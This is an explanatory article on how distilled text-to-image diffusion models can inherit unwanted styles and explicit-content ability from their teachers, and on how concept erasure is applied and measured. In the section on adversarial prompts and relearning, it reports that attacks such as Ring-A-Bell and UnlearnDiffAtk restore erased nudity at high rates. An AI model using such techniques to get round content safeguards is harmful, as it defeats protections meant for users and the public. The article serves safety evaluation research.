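# How Distillation Passes Unwanted Styles and Explicit Content from a Teacher Diffusion Model to Its Student

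## Diffusion models, distillation and concept erasure

Distillation is the training of one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers use it to make image generators small or fast enough for cheap hardware, but the student can also inherit abilities they didn't want it to have. For example, removing every Van Gogh from the retraining images may not stop a compressed text-to-image model from painting like Van Gogh. Shirkavand, Yu and colleagues (2024) report a similar result in *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models*. They cut Stable Diffusion 2.1, an openly available generator, to 80 per cent of its original computation and retrained it on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. They don't describe filtering out Van Gogh's work, but such a collection would contain little of it. The compressed model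 still produced a painting in his style for the prompt "Red Vineyards at Arles by Vincent van Gogh".

An unwanted attribute is a style, kind of content or behaviour that the teacher learned and the developer does not want in the student. Van Gogh's style is the example here, and explicit images are another common one. The attribute can reach the student through output matching, in which training pulls the student's prediction towards the teacher's on the same input. It can also reach the student through initialisation, because the student often starts with the teacher's weights. Using filtered data, which contain no examples of the unwanted attribute, does not change the teacher or its weights, so both routes remain open. How either route can carry a painter's style depends on what a diffusion model predicts and where the prompt enters the prediction.

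### How a diffusion model learns

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the training recipe in the form that later image generators took over. Take a clean image $x_0$. Pick a step $t$ at random between 1 and $T$ (they used $T = 1000$), draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size as the image, and mix the two:

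$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The developer fixes the numbers $\bar\alpha_t$ in advance. They fall from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so that $x_1$ looks like the image and $x_T$ like static. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and has to recover the noise that went into the mixture. Its loss is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right\|^2$$

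where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ for its prediction, the double bars for the distance between prediction and truth, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over steps, images and noise draws. Ho and colleagues derived this loss from a bound on the likelihood of the data, then dropped the weights that the derivation attaches to each step, because the images came out better without them. Dropping them plays down the nearly clean inputs and leaves more of the training to the harder, noisier ones.

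To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise. At each step it subtracts a scaled version of the predicted noise and adds back a little fresh noise, until it reaches $x_0$. The original procedure took a thousand steps; later samplers take a few dozen. Stable Diffusion reduces the computation further by using an autoencoder to compress the image into a smaller array, the latent, and running the diffusion network on that. The formulas stay the same, and $x$ can stand for the image or the latent.

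The predicted noise also has a statistical interpretation, which erasure methods rely on. Up to a negative factor, it approximates the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy data, which points in the direction that makes the input more probable. Subtracting the noise therefore moves the input towards images that are more probable under the model.

Many newer generators, among them the FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SD3.5) families, predict a velocity instead. The method is flow matching, and *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) states its goal as learning a velocity field whose flow carries one probability distribution into another, here noise into images. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, a study of fast generators and explicit content, give the version in current use. In the notation used so far, with a noise level $\sigma$ that runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise),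 the noisy input lies on a straight line between image and noise:

$$x_\sigma=(1-\sigma)\,x_0+\sigma\,\epsilon$$

As $\sigma$ grows, $x_\sigma$ moves at the constant velocity $\epsilon-x_0$, which points from the image towards the noise. The network $v_\theta$ learns to predict this velocity, with the loss

$$L_{\text{flow}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma,x_0,\epsilon}\left\|v_\theta(x_\sigma,\sigma)-(\epsilon-x_0)\right\|^2$$

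and the sampler, which has to lower $\sigma$, follows the prediction backwards.

Sampling takes several steps even though each training path from noise to image is straight, because the paths of many image and noise pairs pass through the same point $x_\sigma$, and the network can only learn the average of their velocities. *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) stresses that this averaged field bends even when each path is straight, and that this would happen even with a perfect network. At $\sigma=1$, for example, the input holds no information about any picture, so the best prediction is the noise minus the mean of all the training images. One full step would land on that mean, which is a blur. Ziv and Sharif use the recommended settings of 28 steps for SD3.5 Large and 50 for FLUX Dev, and each step requires at least one pass through a very large network.

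### Prompts and guidance

A text-to-image model also takes the prompt $c$ as input, so its prediction becomes $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)$. A text encoder turns the words into vectors, which in the older Stable Diffusion models influence the image through cross-attention layers. For each position in the image, such a layer computes a query, compares it with a key for each word and adds in a weighted mix of the words' values. The keys and values are the word vectors multiplied by weight matrices, so those matrices are a convenient place for edits. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, describe cross-attention as a gateway to the prompt and the remaining layers as contributing to a visual concept even when no word mentions it. FLUX and SD3.5 use a transformer instead of the older network and have no separate cross-attention modules, so the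 corresponding edits go to the layers where the text first enters.

A prompt on its own tends to have too weak an effect. Classifier-free guidance strengthens it by exaggerating the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, obtained both predictions from one network by replacing the condition at random, during training, with an empty one, $\varnothing$. At generation the sampler runs the network twice per step and combines the results:

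$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)+\omega\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)\big)$$

When the guidance scale $\omega$ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule with $w=\omega-1$.) If the network predicts 0.2 for one number in the latent without the prompt and 0.5 with it, then at $\omega=7.5$, the scale Shirkavand and colleagues used, the sampler uses $0.2+7.5\times(0.5-0.2)=2.45$. Flow-matching models apply the same rule to velocities instead of noise.

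The justification for guidance comes from Bayes' rule. The ratio of an image's probability given the prompt to its probability without one is proportional to the probability of the prompt given the image. The difference between the two predictions therefore corresponds to the gradient of an implicit classifier, and guidance changes the image so that this classifier would recognise the prompt more confidently. Ho and Salimans note that this holds strictly only for exact predictions; the difference between two outputs of a real network need not be the gradient of any classifier. Guidance makes images look better but reduces their variety.

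### Smaller students and faster students

*A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (Mansourian, Ahmadi et al., 2025) traces distillation to image classifiers. A small student network learned to reproduce the full set of class probabilities that a large teacher network assigned to an image, which carry more information than the correct label alone. In later versions, the student also matched the teacher's intermediate features. When the teacher is a diffusion model, the student learns to match its predicted noise or velocity. Developers distill diffusion models for two different purposes, and the resulting students differ in what they keep of the teacher.

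The older purpose of distillation is to produce a smaller network. Pruning aims to limit the number of non-zero weights in a model while keeping its loss close to the original's. Some methods remove whole blocks that matter little to image quality, while others score individual weights. APTP, the method Shirkavand and colleagues chose, splits the model into several reduced "experts", each for prompts of similar complexity. Pruning damages the images, so the developer retrains the pruned model, called the student, usually on the ordinary noise-prediction loss plus terms that pull its outputs and features towards those of the unpruned teacher.

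The other purpose of distillation is to reduce the number of steps. A few-step student usually has the teacher's size and architecture but generates an image in one to four steps. Meng, Rombach and colleagues (2022), in *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models*, reached that range for Stable Diffusion in two stages. They first trained the student to produce the guided prediction in a single pass, with the guidance scale as an extra input. They then trained it to do in one step what its teacher did in two, made it the new teacher, and repeated the process, halving the number of steps each time. Distilling guidance alone does not reduce the number of steps. For example, the developer of FLUX Dev distilled the guidance of the closed model FLUX Pro into it, and it still takes 50 steps by default.

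The few-step students in current use come from other kinds of training:

- In adversarial training a second network learns to tell the student's images from real ones, and the student learns to defeat it while also following the teacher. According to Ziv and Sharif, SD3.5 Turbo came out of Adversarial Diffusion Distillation (ADD). A variant, LADD, holds the contest in the latent space, on images that the teacher generated, and produced FLUX Schnell. Students of both sorts imitate a guided teacher and then run without separate guidance, so one guidance setting ends up fixed in their weights.
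- Consistency training works on the paths from noise to image. Two points on the same path lead to the same picture, so the student learns to give the same answer from both. Once it does so along the whole path, it can jump from the noise to the end.
- Shortcut training teaches a long step as the sum of two short ones. In Shortcut Consistency Flow Matching (SCFM), which combines it with the consistency idea, the frozen teacher supplies the two short steps for one part of the loss, and the student itself, or a running average of its weights, supplies them for the other. It is much cheaper than ADD or LADD, and its inventors aimed at three to eight steps.

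Distillation does not require a student to share its teacher's weights, but in practice most of these students start from them. A pruned student keeps the teacher's weights that were not removed. Meng and colleagues copied the teacher's weights into the student at every stage because the starting point affects quality considerably, and Ziv and Sharif describe this practice as common in modern text-to-image work. They made their own student, FLUX SCFM, from FLUX Dev with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weight matrices frozen throughout training and learns only a small correction to each, the product of two thin matrices. Nobody outside the company that made FLUX Schnell can check whether it started from its teacher's weights, because the company has not disclosed the teacher. A small network with random initial weights can also learn from a large teacher. Shirkavand and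 colleagues trained one for comparison, which an experimenter needs in order to distinguish what a student got from copied weights from what it learned by imitation.

### Erasing a concept from a trained model

A developer who knows that the teacher has an unwanted attribute may try to remove it. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that censored explicit images after generation. Such filters and corrections to the model's prediction during sampling take little compute, but anyone who has the code can switch them off. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, the developers trained the model from scratch on filtered data, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Concept erasure changes the weights of the trained model so that it no longer generates the chosen concept. The equivalent in language models is called unlearning.

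Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, is the ancestor of many later ones. It starts from a wish about probabilities. Let $\theta^*$ be the original weights, $\theta$ the edited ones and $c$ the concept. The edited model should generate an image less often the more strongly the original associates it with $c$:

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

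The exponent $\eta$ sets the severity. Bayes' rule replaces $P(c\mid x)$ with $P(x\mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient removes $P(c)$, which does not depend on the image, and leaves

$$\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)-\eta\big(\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)\big)$$

Each gradient corresponds to a noise prediction, as above. Substituting the predictions gives the target that the edited model should reach when the prompt is $c$:

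$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\varnothing,t)-\eta\big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\varnothing,t)\big)$$

This is the guidance formula with $-\eta$ in place of $\omega$, hence the name negative guidance. Like ordinary guidance, the ESD target starts from the prediction without a prompt, but it moves away from the concept instead of towards it.

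The training loop needs only the name of the concept, not images. It uses a frozen copy of the model and a trainable one. The trainable copy, prompted with "Van Gogh", partly denoises random noise to produce $x_t$. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in $x_t$ with and without the prompt, and these two predictions determine the target. One gradient step moves the trainable copy's prediction closer to the target. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps. In the numerical example, with $\eta=1$, the target is $0.2-0.3=-0.1$. If the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.2, prompting for Van Gogh at guidance scale 7.5 then gives $0.2+7.5\times(-0.3)=-2.05$ instead of the original 2.45, so guidance moves the picture away from the style.

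Which weights to train depends on the concept. To erase an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues trained only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x), so that the edit takes effect when the prompt names the artist and leaves other artists' styles mostly unchanged. Because nudity can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it, they erased it by training the other layers instead (ESD-u). But Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that ESD-x worked better for nudity too. The ESD loss can also be applied to flow-matching models by using velocities in place of noise. Several newer methods still have this loss at their core, though Ziv and Sharif find that it and related methods work less well on few-step students than on their teachers.

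Unified Concept Editing (UCE) dispenses with gradual training. It treats a matrix $W$ that turns word vectors into keys or values, and looks for the matrix that minimises

$$\sum_{i\in E}\left\|Wc_i-v_i^*\right\|^2+\sum_{j\in P}\left\|Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\right\|^2$$

Here $E$ is the set of concepts to edit, $c_i$ is the vector for one of them, and $v_i^*$ is the output it should produce instead, such as the output for "art". $P$ is the set of concepts to preserve. The expression is quadratic in $W$, so linear algebra gives the minimum directly. The edit changes the outputs for certain words but leaves the later parts of the network unchanged. *HOSE* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of methods that edit only keys and values, because the visual representations further along in the network may still hold traces of the concept and rebuild it.

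ConceptPrune compares the activity of neurons in the feed-forward layers for prompts with and without the concept, then sets the neurons that respond specifically to the concept to zero, without any retraining. Pruning to reduce a model's size is similar, but it removes the parts that matter least to the model's performance.

ESD, UCE and ConceptPrune date from 2023 and 2024 and were all built around Stable Diffusion's older architecture. EraseAnything has since used LoRA to adapt erasure to flow-matching models. UCE and similar methods edit the network's weights, whereas *RASteer* (2026) steers its internal activations away from the concept. If the steering stays outside the weights, a student initialized from a copy of them starts without the protection.

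### Erasure as distillation from an anchor prompt

Erasing a concept raises the question of what the model should generate instead. Many methods answer with an anchor prompt $c'$, such as "cat" for "Grumpy Cat" or "paintings" for "Van Gogh painting". The edited model's images for $c$ should then have the same distribution as the original's images for $c'$. For diffusion models, as Shirkavand and colleagues set out, following earlier work by Kumari and colleagues, this requirement comes down to a squared error between two noise predictions:

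$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c',t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\right\|^2$$

Concept erasure can use the same output matching as ordinary distillation, except that the teacher and student receive different prompts rather than the same one. For example, the original model acts as the teacher and receives "paintings", while the edited model acts as the student and receives "Van Gogh painting". The student learns to respond as if the painter's name were not in its prompt.

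Safe self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD), the method of Kim and colleagues, uses the empty prompt as its anchor. They argued that no one can say which concept should replace "violence" or "nudity", so they trained the model's prediction for the unwanted concept to equal its prediction without a prompt. This corresponds to $\eta=0$ in the ESD target. In the numerical example, the prediction for the concept becomes 0.2, the same as the prediction without a prompt, so the result is 0.2 at any guidance scale. Using the empty prompt also helps when erasing several concepts at once, because the negative directions of ESD could cancel one another.

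SDD takes its target from the model being trained rather than a frozen original, and blocks the gradient through the target so that training adjusts only the prediction for the concept. A second copy of the model, whose weights are a slowly updated average of the trained model's, generates the noisy inputs and is the version the developer keeps. Kim and colleagues added this averaging because the directly trained copy lost image quality and more of the original's knowledge than erasing the concept required.

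Erasure and compression can conflict. For the prompt "Van Gogh painting", a student that imitates an unedited teacher should reproduce the teacher's Van Gogh, while a student under erasure should reproduce the same teacher's response to "paintings". For unrelated prompts, both students should match the teacher, but the anchor objective does not enforce this. Shirkavand and colleagues point out that existing methods typically start from the original weights and assume that the rest of the model's behaviour stays the same; UCE is a partial exception because it includes a list of concepts to preserve. An edited model is therefore the original plus a correction tied to particular prompts. If a developer then uses the edited model as the teacher for a smaller or faster one, the student can receive that correction only through copied weights or through inputs that trigger it.

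## How inheritance is measured

To test whether a student has inherited a style or explicit content, researchers prompt it to generate images and score them with other neural networks. A low score may mean that the student lacks the attribute, but it may also mean that the student follows prompts badly, that its images are poor, or that the prompts failed to trigger the attribute.

### Artistic style

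*ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) used ChatGPT to write 50 prompts for each of five artists. Each prompt consisted of a painting's title and the painter's name. Shirkavand and colleagues tested pruned students in the same way for Van Gogh, Picasso and Monet.

The simplest score for the resulting images is CLIP similarity. CLIP's image and text encoders turn a picture and a matching caption into similar vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between the image and prompt vectors, usually multiplied by 100. It covers the whole prompt, so it mixes subject with style. For "Red Vineyards at Arles by Vincent van Gogh", an image with only the vineyard or only Van Gogh's brushwork still gets part of the score.

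A drop in CLIP similarity also doesn't show that the concept has become unrecognisable. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, therefore added a CLIP error rate, which is the share of images that CLIP classifies as the replacement concept rather than the erased one. When they erased Snoopy with Concept Ablation, an anchor-prompt method, the similarity fell from 74.43 to 59.81, but the error rate was only 5.5 per cent, meaning that CLIP still classified almost every image as Snoopy.

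The ConceptPrune (CP) score compares the model under test with a reference model. For each prompt $p_i$, both generate an image, $x_i$ and $x_i^{\text{ref}}$. With $s$ for CLIP similarity, the score is in effect the percentage of the $N$ prompts on which the tested model's image fits the prompt less well than the reference's:

$$\text{CP}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[s(x_i,p_i)<s(x_i^{\text{ref}},p_i)\big]$$

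A higher score means stronger erasure. The score measures how often the tested model falls short, so a tiny difference counts as much as a large one.

If a model is its own reference and starts from the same noise, the two images are identical, so the inequality never holds and the CP score is always 0. A different model that is equally good at the style should fall short of the reference about half the time, so its score with no erasure would be roughly 50. Shirkavand and colleagues describe the reference as the original, unpruned model, but their published scores use the distilled student. The student's own CP score of 0.0 therefore contains no information about inheritance. The unpruned Stable Diffusion 2.1's score of 44.0 is more useful. With 150 prompts, chance alone gives a standard error of about four points, so the teacher and the student are close to a tie. Using the student as the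 reference does make sense for judging erasure, because damage from pruning would otherwise count as erasure too.

Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD) aim to measure style separately from subject. According to *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024), training uses images with style labels, pulling together the vectors of images that share a label and pushing the others apart. Training also pulls together the vectors of two altered versions of the same image, with alterations chosen to leave the style intact. The style similarity of two images is the cosine between their vectors. Any vector has a cosine of 1 with itself, so a model that serves as its own reference scores 100 on the percentage scale. Shirkavand and colleagues report 100.0 for their distilled student because it is its own reference.

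Other CSD values are harder to interpret. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, tested the measure on 1,799 artworks by 91 artists. For each artist $k$ he computed

$$g_k=w_k-c_k$$

where $w_k$ is the median similarity among the artist's own works and $c_k$ is the highest median similarity to the works of any other artist. A negative gap means that another painter's works typically resemble the artist's more than the artist's own works resemble one another. This happened for 23 of the 91 artists. Two works by Delacroix had a median similarity of 0.372, against 0.455 for a Delacroix and a Goya. Averaging each work's similarity over an artist's whole pool, as evaluations commonly do, reduced the number of negative gaps to 15. For most of the 23 artists the samples were too small to be sure of the sign, and only two had a confidence interval entirely below zero. But the total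 stayed near 22 when Frochte resampled the works.

Frochte attributes the overlap to the training labels, which separate artists but don't identify traditions that several artists share. He notes that CSD's inventors had already seen this problem with impressionist landscape painters and with Picasso and Braque. Monet and Picasso are two of the three artists in the pruning tests. The inventors suggested thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, but these were for deciding whether an artist was in Stable Diffusion 2.1's training data, and they compared averages over many generated images.

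Comparing the CSD scores of several students on the same prompts, with the same reference, is safer than reading one score on its own. A score of 60 doesn't mean that a student has kept 60 per cent of Van Gogh's style. Shirkavand and colleagues don't report how high a different painter from the same tradition scores against that reference, which would also help in interpreting the students' scores.

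### Explicit content

For explicit content, the usual measure is the unsafe rate, which Ziv and Sharif compute with two detectors. The first, NudeNet, draws boxes around body parts and gives each box a confidence score. They count an image as unsafe if at least one box with a confidence of 0.2 or more belongs to one of five classes of explicit nudity. The second, SD-Checker, is the filter that came with early versions of Stable Diffusion. It turns the image into a CLIP vector, compares this with the vectors of a fixed list of unsafe concepts, and flags the image if any similarity exceeds that concept's threshold.

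The detectors differ greatly in strictness. For the same prompts, NudeNet flagged 23 per cent of the images from FLUX Schnell and SD-Checker flagged 56 per cent. Ziv and Sharif consider the two consistent with each other and cite evidence that both agree with human annotators. But the detectors don't always rank models in the same order. FLUX Schnell was slightly safer after erasure with EraseAnything than with ESD according to NudeNet (0.161 against 0.179), but less safe according to SD-Checker (0.526 against 0.471). A small difference on one detector is therefore weak evidence. People would be better judges, but they would have to look at large numbers of explicit images, and Ziv and Sharif relied on the detectors alone. For violence they used a third detector, Q16, which also works on CLIP vectors.

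Some studies that use NudeNet do not report an unsafe rate. Lyu and colleagues counted exposed body parts across all images. If an edit reduced the number of exposed parts in each unsafe image from three to one, that count would fall by two thirds, but the unsafe rate would not change. Shirkavand and colleagues report the percentage by which nudity fell relative to Stable Diffusion 2.1, but readers cannot tell from this figure how often the student still produces it.

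The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of detector. Many studies use I2P, a set of 4,703 risky prompts, many of which don't explicitly request nudity. Ziv and Sharif found it too mild for their purpose and drew 1,000 prompts at random from a much more explicit set, NSFW-56k. NudeNet flagged 4.3 per cent of FLUX Schnell's images on I2P and 23.5 per cent on the explicit prompts. The low starting rate on I2P leaves little room for an edit to show an effect. The direction of the effect can also depend on the prompts. EraseAnything lowered SD3.5 Turbo's rate from 32.3 to 29.9 per cent on the explicit prompts but raised it from 4.5 to 4.7 per cent on I2P. I2P is still the better test of whether a model produces nudity without being asked.

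### General image quality

Safety scores need to be reported with a measure of image quality, because a model that produced only static would have an unsafe rate of zero. Ziv and Sharif saw a milder case when testing their own erasure method. One variant lowered the unsafe rate of SD3.5 Turbo from 0.032 to 0.027 but made the images visibly worse.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image classifier turns every image into a vector of features, and the features of each set are summarised by their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

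$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

$r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated, and a lower FID is better. Shirkavand and colleagues used 5,000 images from COCO, while Ziv and Sharif used 30,000. Because FID depends on the number of images, the two studies' values are not comparable.

FID doesn't measure whether an image fits its prompt, so both studies also report the CLIP similarity between COCO captions and the images generated from them. FID on COCO also reveals little about changes to concepts close to the erased one. When Lyu and colleagues erased Snoopy with ESD, FID on COCO rose only from 13.24 to 13.68, but FID between the edited and original models' pictures of Mickey Mouse was 129, where identical sets would score 0.

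Ziv and Sharif prefer HPSv2, a network trained on a large collection of human preferences to predict how much people would like an image for a given prompt. HPSv2 and FID can diverge. After erasure with ESD, the FID of FLUX SCFM improved from 26.10 to 20.70, while its HPSv2 score barely changed, from 0.2781 to 0.2784.

### Repeated sampling

The unsafe rate per image understates the chance that a user will get an unsafe image over several tries. Ziv and Sharif therefore generated five images per prompt from different noise and also reported the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image. For FLUX Schnell, NudeNet flagged 23.48% of images as unsafe, and 51.90% of prompts had at least one flagged image among the five.

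Suppose every prompt had the same risk and the five images were independent. The chance of five safe images would be $(1-0.2348)^5\approx0.26$, and the chance of at least one unsafe image

$$1-(1-0.2348)^5\approx0.74$$

The measured value is far lower because the risk is concentrated in some prompts. If 56 per cent of the prompts had a 42 per cent risk per image and the rest had none, the average would be about 0.235 and the rate for five tries about 0.52, close to both figures. The real distribution is surely less tidy. In the extreme case where each prompt gave either only safe or only unsafe images, the rate for five tries would equal the rate per image.

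Few-step students may produce less varied images than their teachers. If five images for a prompt look nearly alike, they tend to be all safe or all unsafe, so a student's share of unsafe images can rise more than its share of prompts that yield at least one unsafe image in five tries. The per-image rate describes what one request yields, and the five-try rate comes closer to what a persistent user would find.

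### Ordinary prompts, adversarial prompts and relearning

Testing with ordinary prompts, both those that name the attribute and those that merely make it likely, shows whether the attribute appears in normal use. If it appears, the student has it, but its absence is not proof that the student lacks it, because the student may have the attribute without associating it with those words.

Adversarial prompts test for this possibility. Ring-A-Bell constructs them from the text encoder, without using the image model. UnlearnDiffAtk has access to the model's weights and searches for a suffix to add to each prompt. After erasure with ESD, FLUX SCFM had an unsafe rate of 8 per cent on the explicit prompts from NSFW-56k, but 42 per cent under Ring-A-Bell and 55 per cent under UnlearnDiffAtk. Without erasure, the two attacks reached 84 and 91 per cent, so erasure helped, but far less than it appeared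 to on ordinary prompts. Shirkavand and colleagues instead report how far each method reduced the number of explicit images under adversarial prompts, so higher numbers are better in their results, unlike attack success rates.

A relearning test changes the weights instead of the prompt. The experimenter briefly retrains the model on the removed material and measures how fast the ability returns. Any image model can learn to draw nudes from enough pictures of them, so this speed is informative only when compared with how fast a similar model that never had the ability learns it.

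A failed attempt to relearn an erased concept is also hard to interpret. Ziv and Sharif tried a related attack, ReFlux, which trains a small LoRA correction to restore the concept, and found no meaningful increase in unsafe images from few-step models. They suspect it failed for the same reasons erasure works poorly on these models, such as their sensitivity to small changes in the weights. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether the concept is gone.

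### Controls that isolate inheritance

Finding an attribute in a student does not establish how it got there. Three controls would separate the possible sources, provided that each student gets the same prompts and the same scoring:

| Control | What it removes | What it means if the attribute still appears |
|---|---|---|
| The same student, trained without a teacher | Output matching | Copied weights or the training images are enough |
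| A student with random initialisation, trained with the teacher | Copied weights | Output matching or the training images are enough |
| The same training, with a teacher that lacks the attribute | Both routes from the teacher | The training images, or errors in scoring, account for it |

The training images remain a possible source of a student's explicit content because filters are imperfect. To train FLUX SCFM, for example, Ziv and Sharif kept only images that a classifier scored below 0.2 for explicit content. This retained over 90 per cent of the collection, including any explicit images that the classifier misjudged.

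Shirkavand and colleagues trained students both without distillation and with random initialisation, but they compared them by FID, not by style or nudity. Their runs show that distillation and copied weights help a small model reach good quality sooner, but not which of the two passed on the Van Gogh style. Scoring the same students on the painting prompts would be a start, but the students would also need similar image quality, because a randomly initialised student that still produces poor images might fail to reproduce the style for that reason alone.

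A teacher that lacks the attribute is the hardest control to obtain. An edited teacher may still contain what the edit suppresses, so it cannot serve as this control. Training a teacher from scratch on filtered data, as was done for Stable Diffusion 2.0, is expensive and may not be enough. Lyu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.0 reduced nudity on I2P by less than 30 per cent compared with version 1.4.

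## How matched outputs and copied weights carry an attribute

A student can pick up an unwanted attribute by matching the teacher's outputs and by copying its weights. How much it picks up depends on the inputs it sees during retraining, how heavily the loss counts the teacher's outputs, and how long retraining lasts.

### The retraining loss

Kim, Song and colleagues (2023), in *BK-SDM*, compressed Stable Diffusion by removing whole blocks of the network, then retrained the rest on a sum of three losses. Shirkavand and colleagues use the same sum for their pruned students. Its first part, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{den}}$, is the ordinary denoising loss on the student's prediction $\epsilon_S$. The output-matching loss puts the teacher's prediction $\epsilon_T$ in place of the true noise:

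$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}=\mathbb{E}\left\|\epsilon_T(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_S(x_t,c,t)\right\|^2$$

The feature-matching loss compares the two networks partway through the computation. With $f^l$ for the feature map at layer $l$, the array of numbers that the layer passes on, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}=\mathbb{E}\sum_l\left\|f_T^l(x_t,c,t)-f_S^l(x_t,c,t)\right\|^2$$

The student minimises the weighted total:

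$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{den}}+\lambda_{\text{out}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}+\lambda_{\text{feat}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}$$

Kim, Song and colleagues set both $\lambda$s to 1 and didn't tune them. They compare features at the end of each stage of the network, where the pruned and original models' features have the same shape. A student whose features have a different shape needs small extra layers to convert them, and the developer removes these layers after training.

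### One training step

Suppose the next training example is a photograph of a dog on a beach, with a caption describing it. Frozen encoders turn the photograph into a latent $x_0$ and the caption into vectors $c$. The training program draws a random step $t$ and random noise $\epsilon$, then mixes the noise into the latent to get $x_t$. The teacher and student receive the same $x_t$, $c$ and $t$. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, returns its noise prediction and feature maps. The student returns its own, and one gradient step changes the student's weights to reduce the total loss.

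The denoising and output-matching losses pull the same prediction towards two different values. Completing the square shows where they balance. Apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the student, their sum for one example is

$$(1+\lambda_{\text{out}})\left\|\epsilon_S-\frac{\epsilon+\lambda_{\text{out}}\,\epsilon_T}{1+\lambda_{\text{out}}}\right\|^2$$

The student therefore moves towards a weighted average of the true noise and the teacher's prediction. With $\lambda_{\text{out}}=1$, if the true noise at one position is 0.3 and the teacher predicts 0.5, the student's target is 0.4.

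In few-step distillation, the student's target is usually a latent several of the teacher's sampling steps ahead. *SDXL-Lightning* (Lin, Wang and Yang, 2024) distills SDXL, a larger successor to the early Stable Diffusion models. The teacher starts at $x_t$ and takes several ordinary sampling steps to produce a less noisy latent, which the student learns to reach in one step. In the first stage, which goes from 128 steps to 32, the loss is still a squared error, and the teacher uses classifier-free guidance with a scale of 6. This guidance exaggerates the prompt's effect, so the student's targets already include that exaggeration.

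Lin and colleagues replaced the squared error with an adversarial loss when distilling from 32 steps down to one. A few-step student applies its network too few times to reproduce every sharp change in the teacher's output, so training it with a squared error produces blurry images. With the adversarial loss, a second network learns to distinguish the student's results from the teacher's, so the student still has to produce what the teacher would. Lin and colleagues selected their training images by size, aesthetic score and sharpness, but the teacher uses those images only as starting points.

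### Why filtered images come with unfiltered targets

Filtering leaves the function $\epsilon_T$ as it was, and the consequence is easiest to see in terms of averages. Like a velocity predictor, a noise predictor learns an average over everything that could have produced $x_t$, weighted by how likely each possibility is under the caption. A student trained on filtered data alone learns the average over filtered images. The teacher returns the average over everything in its own training set. If the student had enough capacity to minimise the first two losses exactly, it would arrive at

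$$\epsilon_S=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{filtered}}[\epsilon\mid x_t,c]+\lambda_{\text{out}}\,\epsilon_T(x_t,c,t)}{1+\lambda_{\text{out}}}$$

At low noise, the two averages hardly differ. The dog is visible in $x_t$, only a narrow range of noise could have produced it, and what the teacher learned about Van Gogh doesn't affect its prediction. At high noise, almost any image could have produced $x_t$. If the caption is "a painting of a wheat field", the teacher's average includes the Van Goghs from its training set, even though the image used to make this $x_t$ is a harmless amateur watercolour.

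In *Random Conditioning with Distillation for Data-Efficient Diffusion Model Compression*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) added noise to an image of one thing and had the model denoise it under a prompt for another. The result kept the original content when there was little noise and followed the prompt when there was a lot. Only a narrow range in between gave visibly faulty mixtures. They also note that noisy versions of different images become more alike as the noise grows, until all of them follow the same Gaussian distribution. Filtering the images therefore barely changes the student's inputs at the noisiest steps, where the captions determine what it can learn.

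The same study found a limit to output matching in a preliminary experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The teacher could draw all ten digits, but a student trained to match its outputs on a dataset without the digit 3 could not draw a 3. By contrast, in a well-known early experiment with image classifiers, a student learned to recognise 3s without ever seeing one, because the teacher's probabilities for other digits reflect how much each resembles a 3. A noise prediction holds little information of that kind because it applies to one particular noisy image.

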